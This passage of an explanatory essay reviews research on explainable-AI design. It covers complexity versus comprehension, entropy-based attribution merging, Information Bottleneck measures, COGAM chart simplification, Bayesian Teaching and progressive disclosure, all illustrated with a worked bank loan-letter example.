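A defender of complexity scores could object that none of these studies isolates complexity. The musical flow chart lengthened the explanation but also added a description of the process. The four explanations of disease risk differed in their information, format and accompanying questions. Even in Liedeker and colleagues' study, where the number of features varied within each type, every extra feature also added a fact. If people did better with a longer explanation, they may have benefited from the added facts despite the length.

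The objection is right that the studies can't measure how much an extra line reduces comprehension when the information stays the same. The alien experiments come closer to measuring this, and in them extra material usually slowed people down.

That still doesn't make the score a good general measure of comprehension. Researchers use complexity scores to compare explanations that differ in content, such as a counterfactual and a feature attribution. If a one-sentence counterfactual scores as simpler than a seven-bar chart but people answer fewer questions correctly from it, the score is a poor guide to comprehension, whatever the reason. The pension experiment supports the same point, because people's performance changed with the content of the explanations even though no one kind was consistently shorter.

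The effect of extra detail can also depend on how it is delivered. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* describes an experiment that varied the amount of information separately from whether people received it all at once or in stages. The two interacted, so an experiment that changes only the amount could get a different result in a different interface.

The bank could separate the effect of length from the effect of information by testing three versions of its letter to the original applicant. The first would have only the two lines for debt and late payments. The second would add two lines irrelevant to the decision, such as a reference number and the branch's address. The third would have the full four-line attribution. A different group of readers would see each version and answer "Would a higher income have improved the score?", with "can't say" and "don't know"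 among the options.

Readers of either incomplete letter should answer "can't say". If fewer do so when the letter includes the address and reference number, the extra length alone has hurt comprehension. Readers of the full letter, which is as long as the padded one, should answer "yes", because a contribution of +1 from an above-average income implies that earning more helps. If they do, the bank will know that the two extra lines of information were worth reading. If many readers of the two-line letter confidently answer "no", the bank will also know that they mistook a missing number for a zero.

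## How designers balance complexity and comprehension

If the bank shortens its forty-line letter, it can start by dropping the many features that barely moved the score, which saves the applicant reading time with little loss. Later cuts remove lines that somebody needs, such as the income line needed to answer the question about overtime. From then on, each cut makes the letter quicker to read but less useful, and the designer has to weigh the reader's effort against their comprehension.

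More content doesn't always mean more effort, though. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) report in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* that studies disagree about whether explanations raise workload, lower it or hardly change it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a decrease in a study of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings by trying a few at a time. People given explanations in the form of rules rated the task's mental demand at 59.4 out of 100, down from 64.1 in the baseline phase, and their effort at 54.5, down from 60.8. The same people rated both phases, so practice may account for part of the drop. But an explanation can plausibly save work, because a reader without one has to guess at the reasons.

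### Lowering complexity and nothing else

A designer who aims only for low complexity has no reason to stop simplifying an explanation. The merging algorithms of Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this problem. Different attribution methods often give different numbers for the same decision, and the researchers wanted to combine several attributions into one whose entropy, or spread of weight, was no higher than that of any original.

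Averaging doesn't achieve this. In the earlier two-feature example, (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have the lowest possible entropy, but their average has the highest.

The first algorithm searches between each original explanation and the average, in both directions. It changes one feature slightly at a time, keeps the change only if entropy falls, and picks the lowest-entropy point it has reached. In the two-feature example, it can't improve on the originals, and from the average it ends up with all the weight on one feature. The merged explanation therefore names a single feature even though the two originals disagree, and entropy gives no basis for choosing which one.

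The second algorithm finds the lowest-entropy point on the straight line between each pair of attributions, and these points become the candidates for the next round. A mixture can have lower entropy than both originals only where positive and negative values cancel out, so mixing two attributions that have the same sign for every feature never improves on the better one.

Suppose one method gives the original applicant's correct attribution (debt −5, late payments −2, years employed −1, income +1) and another gives the same values except for income, which it wrongly reports as −1. Both attributions have an entropy of 1.15. Their average has an income value of 0 and an entropy of only 0.90, so the algorithm chooses the average. The applicant's letter would then imply that income made no difference, when it had added a point and the two methods had disagreed about it.

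Bhatt and colleagues tried both algorithms on an attribution for an image of a handwritten 4. The best single method had an entropy of 3.688, equivalent to about 40 equally weighted pixels. The first algorithm reduced this to 3.575, or about 36 pixels, and the second to 3.208, or about 25. They acknowledge that entropy is lowest when a single pixel has all the weight, which would hardly explain why the model recognised a 4. They did not test whether people understood the merged maps better.

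Improving one score can also worsen another. The same paper includes a method that explains a case by averaging the explanations of similar cases, so that small changes in the input have less effect on the result. On hospital data with 17 features, average sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.31, but average entropy rose from 2.33 to 2.61. The researchers optimised one criterion at a time and left combining them to future work.

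### One measure for effort, another for understanding

Sanneman and colleagues treat effort and understanding as two targets with a separate measure for each. They use the *Information Bottleneck*, a method from information theory for simplifying data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else:

$$\text{maximise} \quad I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the original detail, $Y$ is what the reader should be able to predict, and $Z$ is the simplified version that the reader sees. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The informativeness of the simplified version, $I(Y;Z)$, is how much it reveals about $Y$, and its complexity, $I(X;Z)$, is how much of the original detail it keeps. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit of detail kept.

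Suppose each of the bank's applicants owes $4,000, $7,000, $22,000 or $25,000, and these debts are equally common. They contribute +2, +1, −4 and −5 points respectively. Each applicant also lives in one of two equally common postcodes, which the model ignores. The bank wants to explain how many points an applicant's debt contributed, and sets $\beta$ at 0.5.

| What the bank says | Informativeness (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness − 0.5 × complexity |
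|---|---|---|---|
| Exact debt and postcode | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Exact debt | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Low" or "high" debt | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best explanation gives the exact debt and leaves out the postcode, because the postcode adds complexity without helping anyone predict the points. But this depends heavily on $\beta$, the penalty on complexity. If $\beta$ is above 1, it is best to give no explanation.

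Informativeness also has a weakness, which is that it treats all mistakes alike. The bank could group the two low debts together and the two high debts together, or it could group $4,000 with $22,000 and $7,000 with $25,000. Both groupings have one bit of complexity and one bit of informativeness, but only the first is any use to a reader. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judge their explanations by *distortion*, the average squared error of the best possible prediction from the simplified version:

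$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{Y}(Z_i) - Y_i\right)^2$$

For the low and high groups, the best predictions are +1.5 and −4.5 points. Each is off by half a point, so the distortion is 0.25. For the odd grouping, the best predictions are −1 and −2 points. Each is off by three points, so the distortion is 9.

### Testing the two measures on people

The researchers tested these measures on explanations of *reward functions*, which assign points to what an autonomous agent does. In one experiment, the agent crossed a grid of 25 squares worth between −1 and +1 points each. The values either fell steadily with distance from the best square or were random. In the other, the agent collected coloured samples. Their value changed with how much blue they contained, either smoothly or in abrupt steps.

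The explanations were heat maps that grouped the squares or colours into one to eight regions. Normally, more complex maps also have less distortion. To separate complexity from distortion, the researchers also made maps suited to the wrong target. For example, a map that divides the grid into vertical strips can have as many regions as a good map but reveal much less about the points.

Each participant saw two maps, one for each version of the reward function. After each map, they ranked the features by importance, chose the path they thought would earn the most points, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The ranking score compares the order of features in pairs. Someone who swapped only the last two of the four loan features would match the true ranking on five of the seven ordered pairs that appear in either ranking, and score 0.71. The path score runs from 0 for the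 worst possible path to 1 for the best.

Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed the colour experiment. After exclusions, the analysis covered 45 in each. The table gives the correlations, with an asterisk for each statistically significant one.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and path choice | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83* | −0.68* | +0.53* |
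| Smooth grid | −0.97* | −0.63* | +0.23 |
| Smooth colour values | −0.47* | weak | +0.24 |
| Stepped colour values | −0.40* | weak | +0.18 |

In all four conditions, people ranked the features less accurately when distortion was higher. Workload also rose with complexity in all four, but the increase was significant only for the random grid. The two colour results may be weaker than they look, because their published p-values of 0.06 and 0.11 seem to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.24 would give a p-value of about 0.11 in a two-sided test.

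Sanneman and colleagues then pooled the two conditions in each experiment and accounted for some people giving higher workload ratings than others. Complexity was significantly related to workload in both analyses. The evidence for this link is therefore reasonable, but much weaker than the evidence that distortion predicts how well people rank features.

Distortion did not predict path choice in the colour experiment, even in the pooled analysis (p = 0.12), perhaps because some people found the best path by guessing. The layout may also have made the task harder. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares that people had to cross, but in the colour experiment, they had to read the value of each colour from one chart and apply it to samples in another. Distortion doesn't account for that extra step, because it depends only on the grouping and the rewards.

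The results support using one measure to predict workload and another to predict understanding. A map of vertical strips and a map that groups squares of similar value can have the same complexity, so complexity alone gives a designer no reason to prefer the one that people learn more from. But the researchers tested complexity only against workload and distortion only against understanding, so the study doesn't show how well complexity alone would have predicted understanding. Some maps also had only a single region, so nobody could learn from them which squares were worth more, and including these maps probably strengthened the correlations with distortion.

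Distortion is also limited in practice because calculating it requires the true reward function. The bank could do this for its own loan model, but an outside auditor without access to the model would have to estimate it.

### Counting what a reader sees in a chart

The Information Bottleneck measures an explanation's complexity in bits, regardless of how it looks. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) instead counted the visible parts of charts, then measured how long people took to read them.

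COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, starts from the generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as the loan model does, but allows each contribution to follow a curve. A reader of a full GAM sees one line chart per feature. A *sparse linear model* is simpler because it keeps only some of the features and gives each a fixed weight, shown as a single bar. COGAM combines the two by showing curves for some features, bars for others and nothing for the rest.

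To estimate the workload of such a display, Abdul and colleagues divide each curve into *visual chunks* at its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and counts as three chunks. They calculate the total as

$$\text{load} \propto N + aS + bB$$

where $N$ is the number of chunks in the curves, $S$ is the number of straight-line charts and $B$ is the number of bars. The weights $a$ and $b$ allow for the possibility that a straight line or a bar takes more or less effort than a section of a curve.

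To find the weights, the researchers timed people as they studied and memorised one of 27 versions of an explanation of house prices, with 4, 8 or 12 features. The analysis covered 305 people. By its estimates, each additional section of a curve added about 4% to the reading time, each straight-line chart about 7% and each bar about 5%. Going from 4 bars to 12 would therefore increase the reading time by nearly half.

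The published weights are 1.83 for a straight-line chart and 0.686 for a bar. The second figure looks like a mistake, because it is roughly the ratio of a bar's weight to a straight-line chart's. The same estimates give a bar a weight of about 1.2 relative to a section of a curve, so the published formula would underweight bars compared with curves. People still read bars faster than straight-line charts, which was the reason for using bars.

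The evidence for counting turning points is also weak. In the original analysis, people took longer to read explanations with more curves, but slightly less time when the same number of curves had more chunks. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks, so the experiment could hardly separate their effects. The analysis, which also included people's age and how well they remembered the explanation, accounted for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. A designer could use the formula to compare displays that differ a lot, but not to choose between two that differ by one bend in a curve.

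### Simplifying the curves

COGAM simplifies displays by dropping the features that are least informative about the outcome, replacing nearly linear curves with straight lines, and smoothing the remaining curves. Removing features tends to make the remaining curves more wiggly, because the model fits noise to compensate for the loss, so the program smooths more strongly as it removes more features. It tries many combinations of these changes and gives the designer a range of displays that differ in cognitive load and accuracy.

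How much accuracy a simpler display loses depends on the data. Abdul and colleagues tried four datasets. In two of them, some COGAM displays were about as accurate as the full GAM, with a cognitive load as low as the sparse linear model's. In a third, designers would have to give up accuracy for each reduction in load. In the fourth, on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM. Some COGAM displays roughly matched the sparse linear model's accuracy there at a lower load, apparently because a few curves could replace a larger number of bars.

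For the main study, the researchers chose a COGAM display from one of the favourable datasets, Boston house prices. They report 398 participants, although the three groups add up to 381. Each participant studied one of the three types of explanation, then drew or entered what they remembered. They then saw the explanation again and answered counterfactual questions about how much the price would change if one feature changed from one value to another.

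| | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Memory of the explanation | Better | Better | Worst |
| Error on counterfactual questions | Largest | Middle | Smallest |

COGAM was as quick to read and as memorable as the sparse linear model, and people answered counterfactual questions more accurately with it. They answered most accurately with the full GAM, even though COGAM had simplified it without making the explanation less accurate.

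The bars were the simplest display but the hardest to use for this task, perhaps partly because they require more arithmetic. Readers can look up the price effect at two points on a curve and compare them, but with a bar they have to multiply the weight by the change. Some participants complained about the arithmetic or found negative weights confusing.

People's ratings don't show clearly which explanation was easiest. They rated the mental effort of reading all three about equally, at an average of 5.77 out of 7. The paper contradicts itself on ease of understanding. It reports a statistical result in favour of the two simpler displays, then calls one of them, the sparse linear model, the least easy to understand.

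To reach the main tasks, participants had to score at least 80% on a test of reading charts, and only about one in five of the 1,858 people who attempted the study passed. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users aren't qualified to interpret explanations like these. COGAM may be a good compromise for people who read charts well, but the study can't show how it would work for a typical loan applicant.

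### Two ways to choose

Suppose the bank tests letters with two, four and eight features on refused applicants and gets the results below. The figures are invented.

| Features in the letter | Average reading time | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 seconds | 60% |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 82% |
| 8 | 41 seconds | 80% |

The bank could cap the effort and choose the letter with the highest comprehension within the cap. With a cap of 25 seconds, it would choose the letter with four features. Or it could set a minimum for comprehension and choose the letter that meets it with the least effort. With a minimum of 75%, it would choose the same letter.

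The bank would reject the eight-feature letter under both rules, because that letter takes longer than the four-feature one and people answer slightly fewer questions correctly. The bank would prefer four features even if the cap were a minute.

The rules can still lead to different choices. If the bank caps reading time at 15 seconds, only the two-feature letter qualifies, and applicants get 40% of the questions wrong. If it requires 75% comprehension, it has to accept a letter that takes 20 seconds to read, which is too long if its staff have only 15. A cap suits a loan officer with a queue of files, while a minimum suits an applicant who is about to act on the letter, because reading for another eight seconds matters far less than paying off the wrong debt. If the minimum were 90%, no letter would qualify, and the bank would know that it had to redesign the letter instead of choosing the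 best of the existing ones.

Sanneman and colleagues suggest the first rule for their own measures. The designer would set the highest acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. This is a sensible way to narrow the options before testing. But it assumes that complexity predicts workload reliably enough to convert one into the other, which is doubtful when the correlations are around 0.2.

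The two-point difference between four and eight features could also be due to sampling error. If 100 people had each answered one question about each letter, the margin of error would be about 11 points. People might actually understand the eight-feature letter slightly better, which could make it the better choice under a generous cap. The four-feature letter takes half the time, which is a stronger reason to choose it than its two-point advantage.

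The result also depends on which questions the bank asks. If none of them concerns the four features that only the longest letter includes, the test can show that those features hurt comprehension but not that they help it. Asking applicants whether a letter seems clear and detailed enough, as Liedeker and colleagues did, would not provide the percentages that either rule needs.

### Fitting the explanation to the reader

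The best letter may differ from one reader to the next. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a way of making this choice called *Bayesian Teaching*. The program that selects the explanation uses a model of how the reader learns:

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)$$

The probability of choosing an explanation $x$ is proportional to $P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)$. The first factor is the model's estimate of how likely the reader is to reach the intended belief, $\Theta$, from that explanation. The second is a preference set in advance, which designers often use to favour simpler explanations.

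For example, the bank could describe an applicant's finances with one line ("debt-to-income ratio: 0.63") or two ("debt: $25,000; income: $40,000"). Suppose it prefers the shorter version by 0.6 to 0.4. A loan officer has a 90% chance of drawing the right conclusion from the ratio and a 95% chance from the two amounts. For an applicant, the chances are 30% and 80%.

For the officer, the ratio scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the two amounts score 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the bank should send the ratio. For the applicant, the scores are 0.18 and 0.32, so the bank should send the two amounts. The preference for brevity is the same for the officer and the applicant, but the applicant's trouble understanding the ratio outweighs it.

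I made up these percentages, and real ones are difficult to find. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the reader will produce unreliable and confusing explanations, and they want researchers to state the model explicitly so that they can test it. Their framework shows where to use the results of comprehension tests in the calculation, but it doesn't replace the tests.

Designers also have to consider what the reader wants to do. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, one student who could see the weights worked backwards to find a change that would flip the prediction. The total had to fall by 290 and the weight for a mushroom's height was 90, so the height had to fall by just over 3. With the weights hidden, participants had no sensible way to do this calculation. Students given rules could just remember the threshold at the top of the tree and move a value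 across it.

This suggests giving weights to people who can keep the explanation and want to calculate a change, and a memorable threshold to people who have to act from memory. It is only a starting point, because the sessions were designed to study how people reason, not how well. In the larger experiment, the better format also varied with the data, and crossing a tree's threshold often failed to change the network's decision. The earlier comparisons that Bin Rawshan and colleagues review are also mixed, with some favoring rules and others favoring weights.

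Experience with AI also seems to affect what people want from explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people using DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. The ten novices tended to be happy with its explanations, while the ten experts more often found them incomplete or short on detail. The difference in overall ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), and the ratings don't show which group understood the explanations better.

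### Pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps

When a short explanation tends to lead readers to a wrong conclusion, the designer can add a second one to correct it. Xuan and colleagues developed this idea in 2025, after finding in an earlier study that people often read more into an explanation than it contains. They first list what readers can and cannot conclude from an explanation, then look for a second explanation that fills the gap most likely to mislead.

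In one example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient might think that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual shows that a smaller change in blood pressure together with more exercise would alter the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution corrects that impression.

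Xuan and colleagues want the second explanation to add something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without repeating too much of the first. The two should also have enough in common for readers to connect them. They express the gain from adding explanation $Y$ to explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that the two explanations share. Suppose the bank's counterfactual letter contains two units of information, the feature attribution contains four, and they share one. Adding the attribution to the letter gains three units. With no overlap the gain would be four, but the reader might not see how the two explanations fit together, so the highest gain isn't the goal.

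Calculating this gain still requires further choices. The paper suggests estimating $H$ from the explanation's length, its number of features or new concepts, or the visual chunks that COGAM counts. Other researchers use these same quantities to measure complexity and treat lower values as better. Here higher values are better, although Xuan and colleagues expect each addition to contribute less as the explanation grows. The formula subtracts repetition but not reading time, so designers can't use it to determine when a pair has become too much to read.

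The loan case also shows that users can misunderstand a decision even when they have two explanations of it. An applicant with both the counterfactual and the attribution might add back only the two points listed for late payments and wrongly conclude that a clean payment record would not have been enough.

No user study has tested the proposal yet. Xuan and colleagues plan to test whether pairs of explanations reduce misconceptions better than a statement of each explanation's limits, and whether overly complex pairs increase workload. Designers need both results before they can assume that a pair works better than a single explanation.

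### Showing an explanation in stages

The bank could also keep all forty lines but show only a few at first. Software designers call this *progressive disclosure* and have used it since the Xerox Star, an early office computer. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applies it to explanations of AI after two studies in which users' needs conflicted. A system might show a risk score with a short explanation in plain language, and provide more detail when the user asks. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, in which people explain things when the situation calls for it.

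*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends much the same for people who are tired or short of time. Its evidence comes from users and experts, some of whom described having 30 plots "slapped down" in front of them. Users also preferred guidance to seeing everything at once. These statements are good reasons to try a layered design, but they report preferences and don't show whether the design improves understanding.

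The DashAI experiment compared two ways of presenting the same three kinds of explanation. Ten people generated and analysed them one after another, while the other ten worked with all three together. One explanation was a chart of how the prediction changes with a single feature, another ranked the features by overall importance, and the third was a SHAP attribution for one case.

Abarca and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between the groups (U = 38, p = 0.38). The U statistic comes from comparing each person in one group with each person in the other, which makes 100 pairs, and a value of 50 would mean that neither group tended to give higher ratings. The result of 38 is some way from 50, but with only ten people per group, the gap could easily be due to chance. Staging may still affect satisfaction, but any difference in this study was too small to detect in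 a sample this size.

It also had participants rate their own comprehension in the satisfaction questionnaire rather than testing it directly. At least 80% completed each of the explanation tasks, but the published rates combine the two groups, and the tasks included operating the software as well as interpreting its output. People in the staged group still had to go through all three explanations, whereas the main attraction of progressive disclosure is that readers can choose to stop after the first layer.

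The main risk of layered explanations is that users may read only the first layer. One user in the 2025 study said that people often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. If the bank's first layer reads "Your debt was the main reason", and the line about income is two clicks away, many applicants will never see that line. The first layer should make sense alone and state plainly that other features also affected the decision.

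Staging also makes complexity harder to score. The bank's letter might have one line on the first screen, four on the second and forty on the third, so its complexity depends on how far the applicant reads. To find out whether the design works, the bank would have to record which screens each applicant opens and then ask everyone the same comprehension questions, including those who read only the first line.
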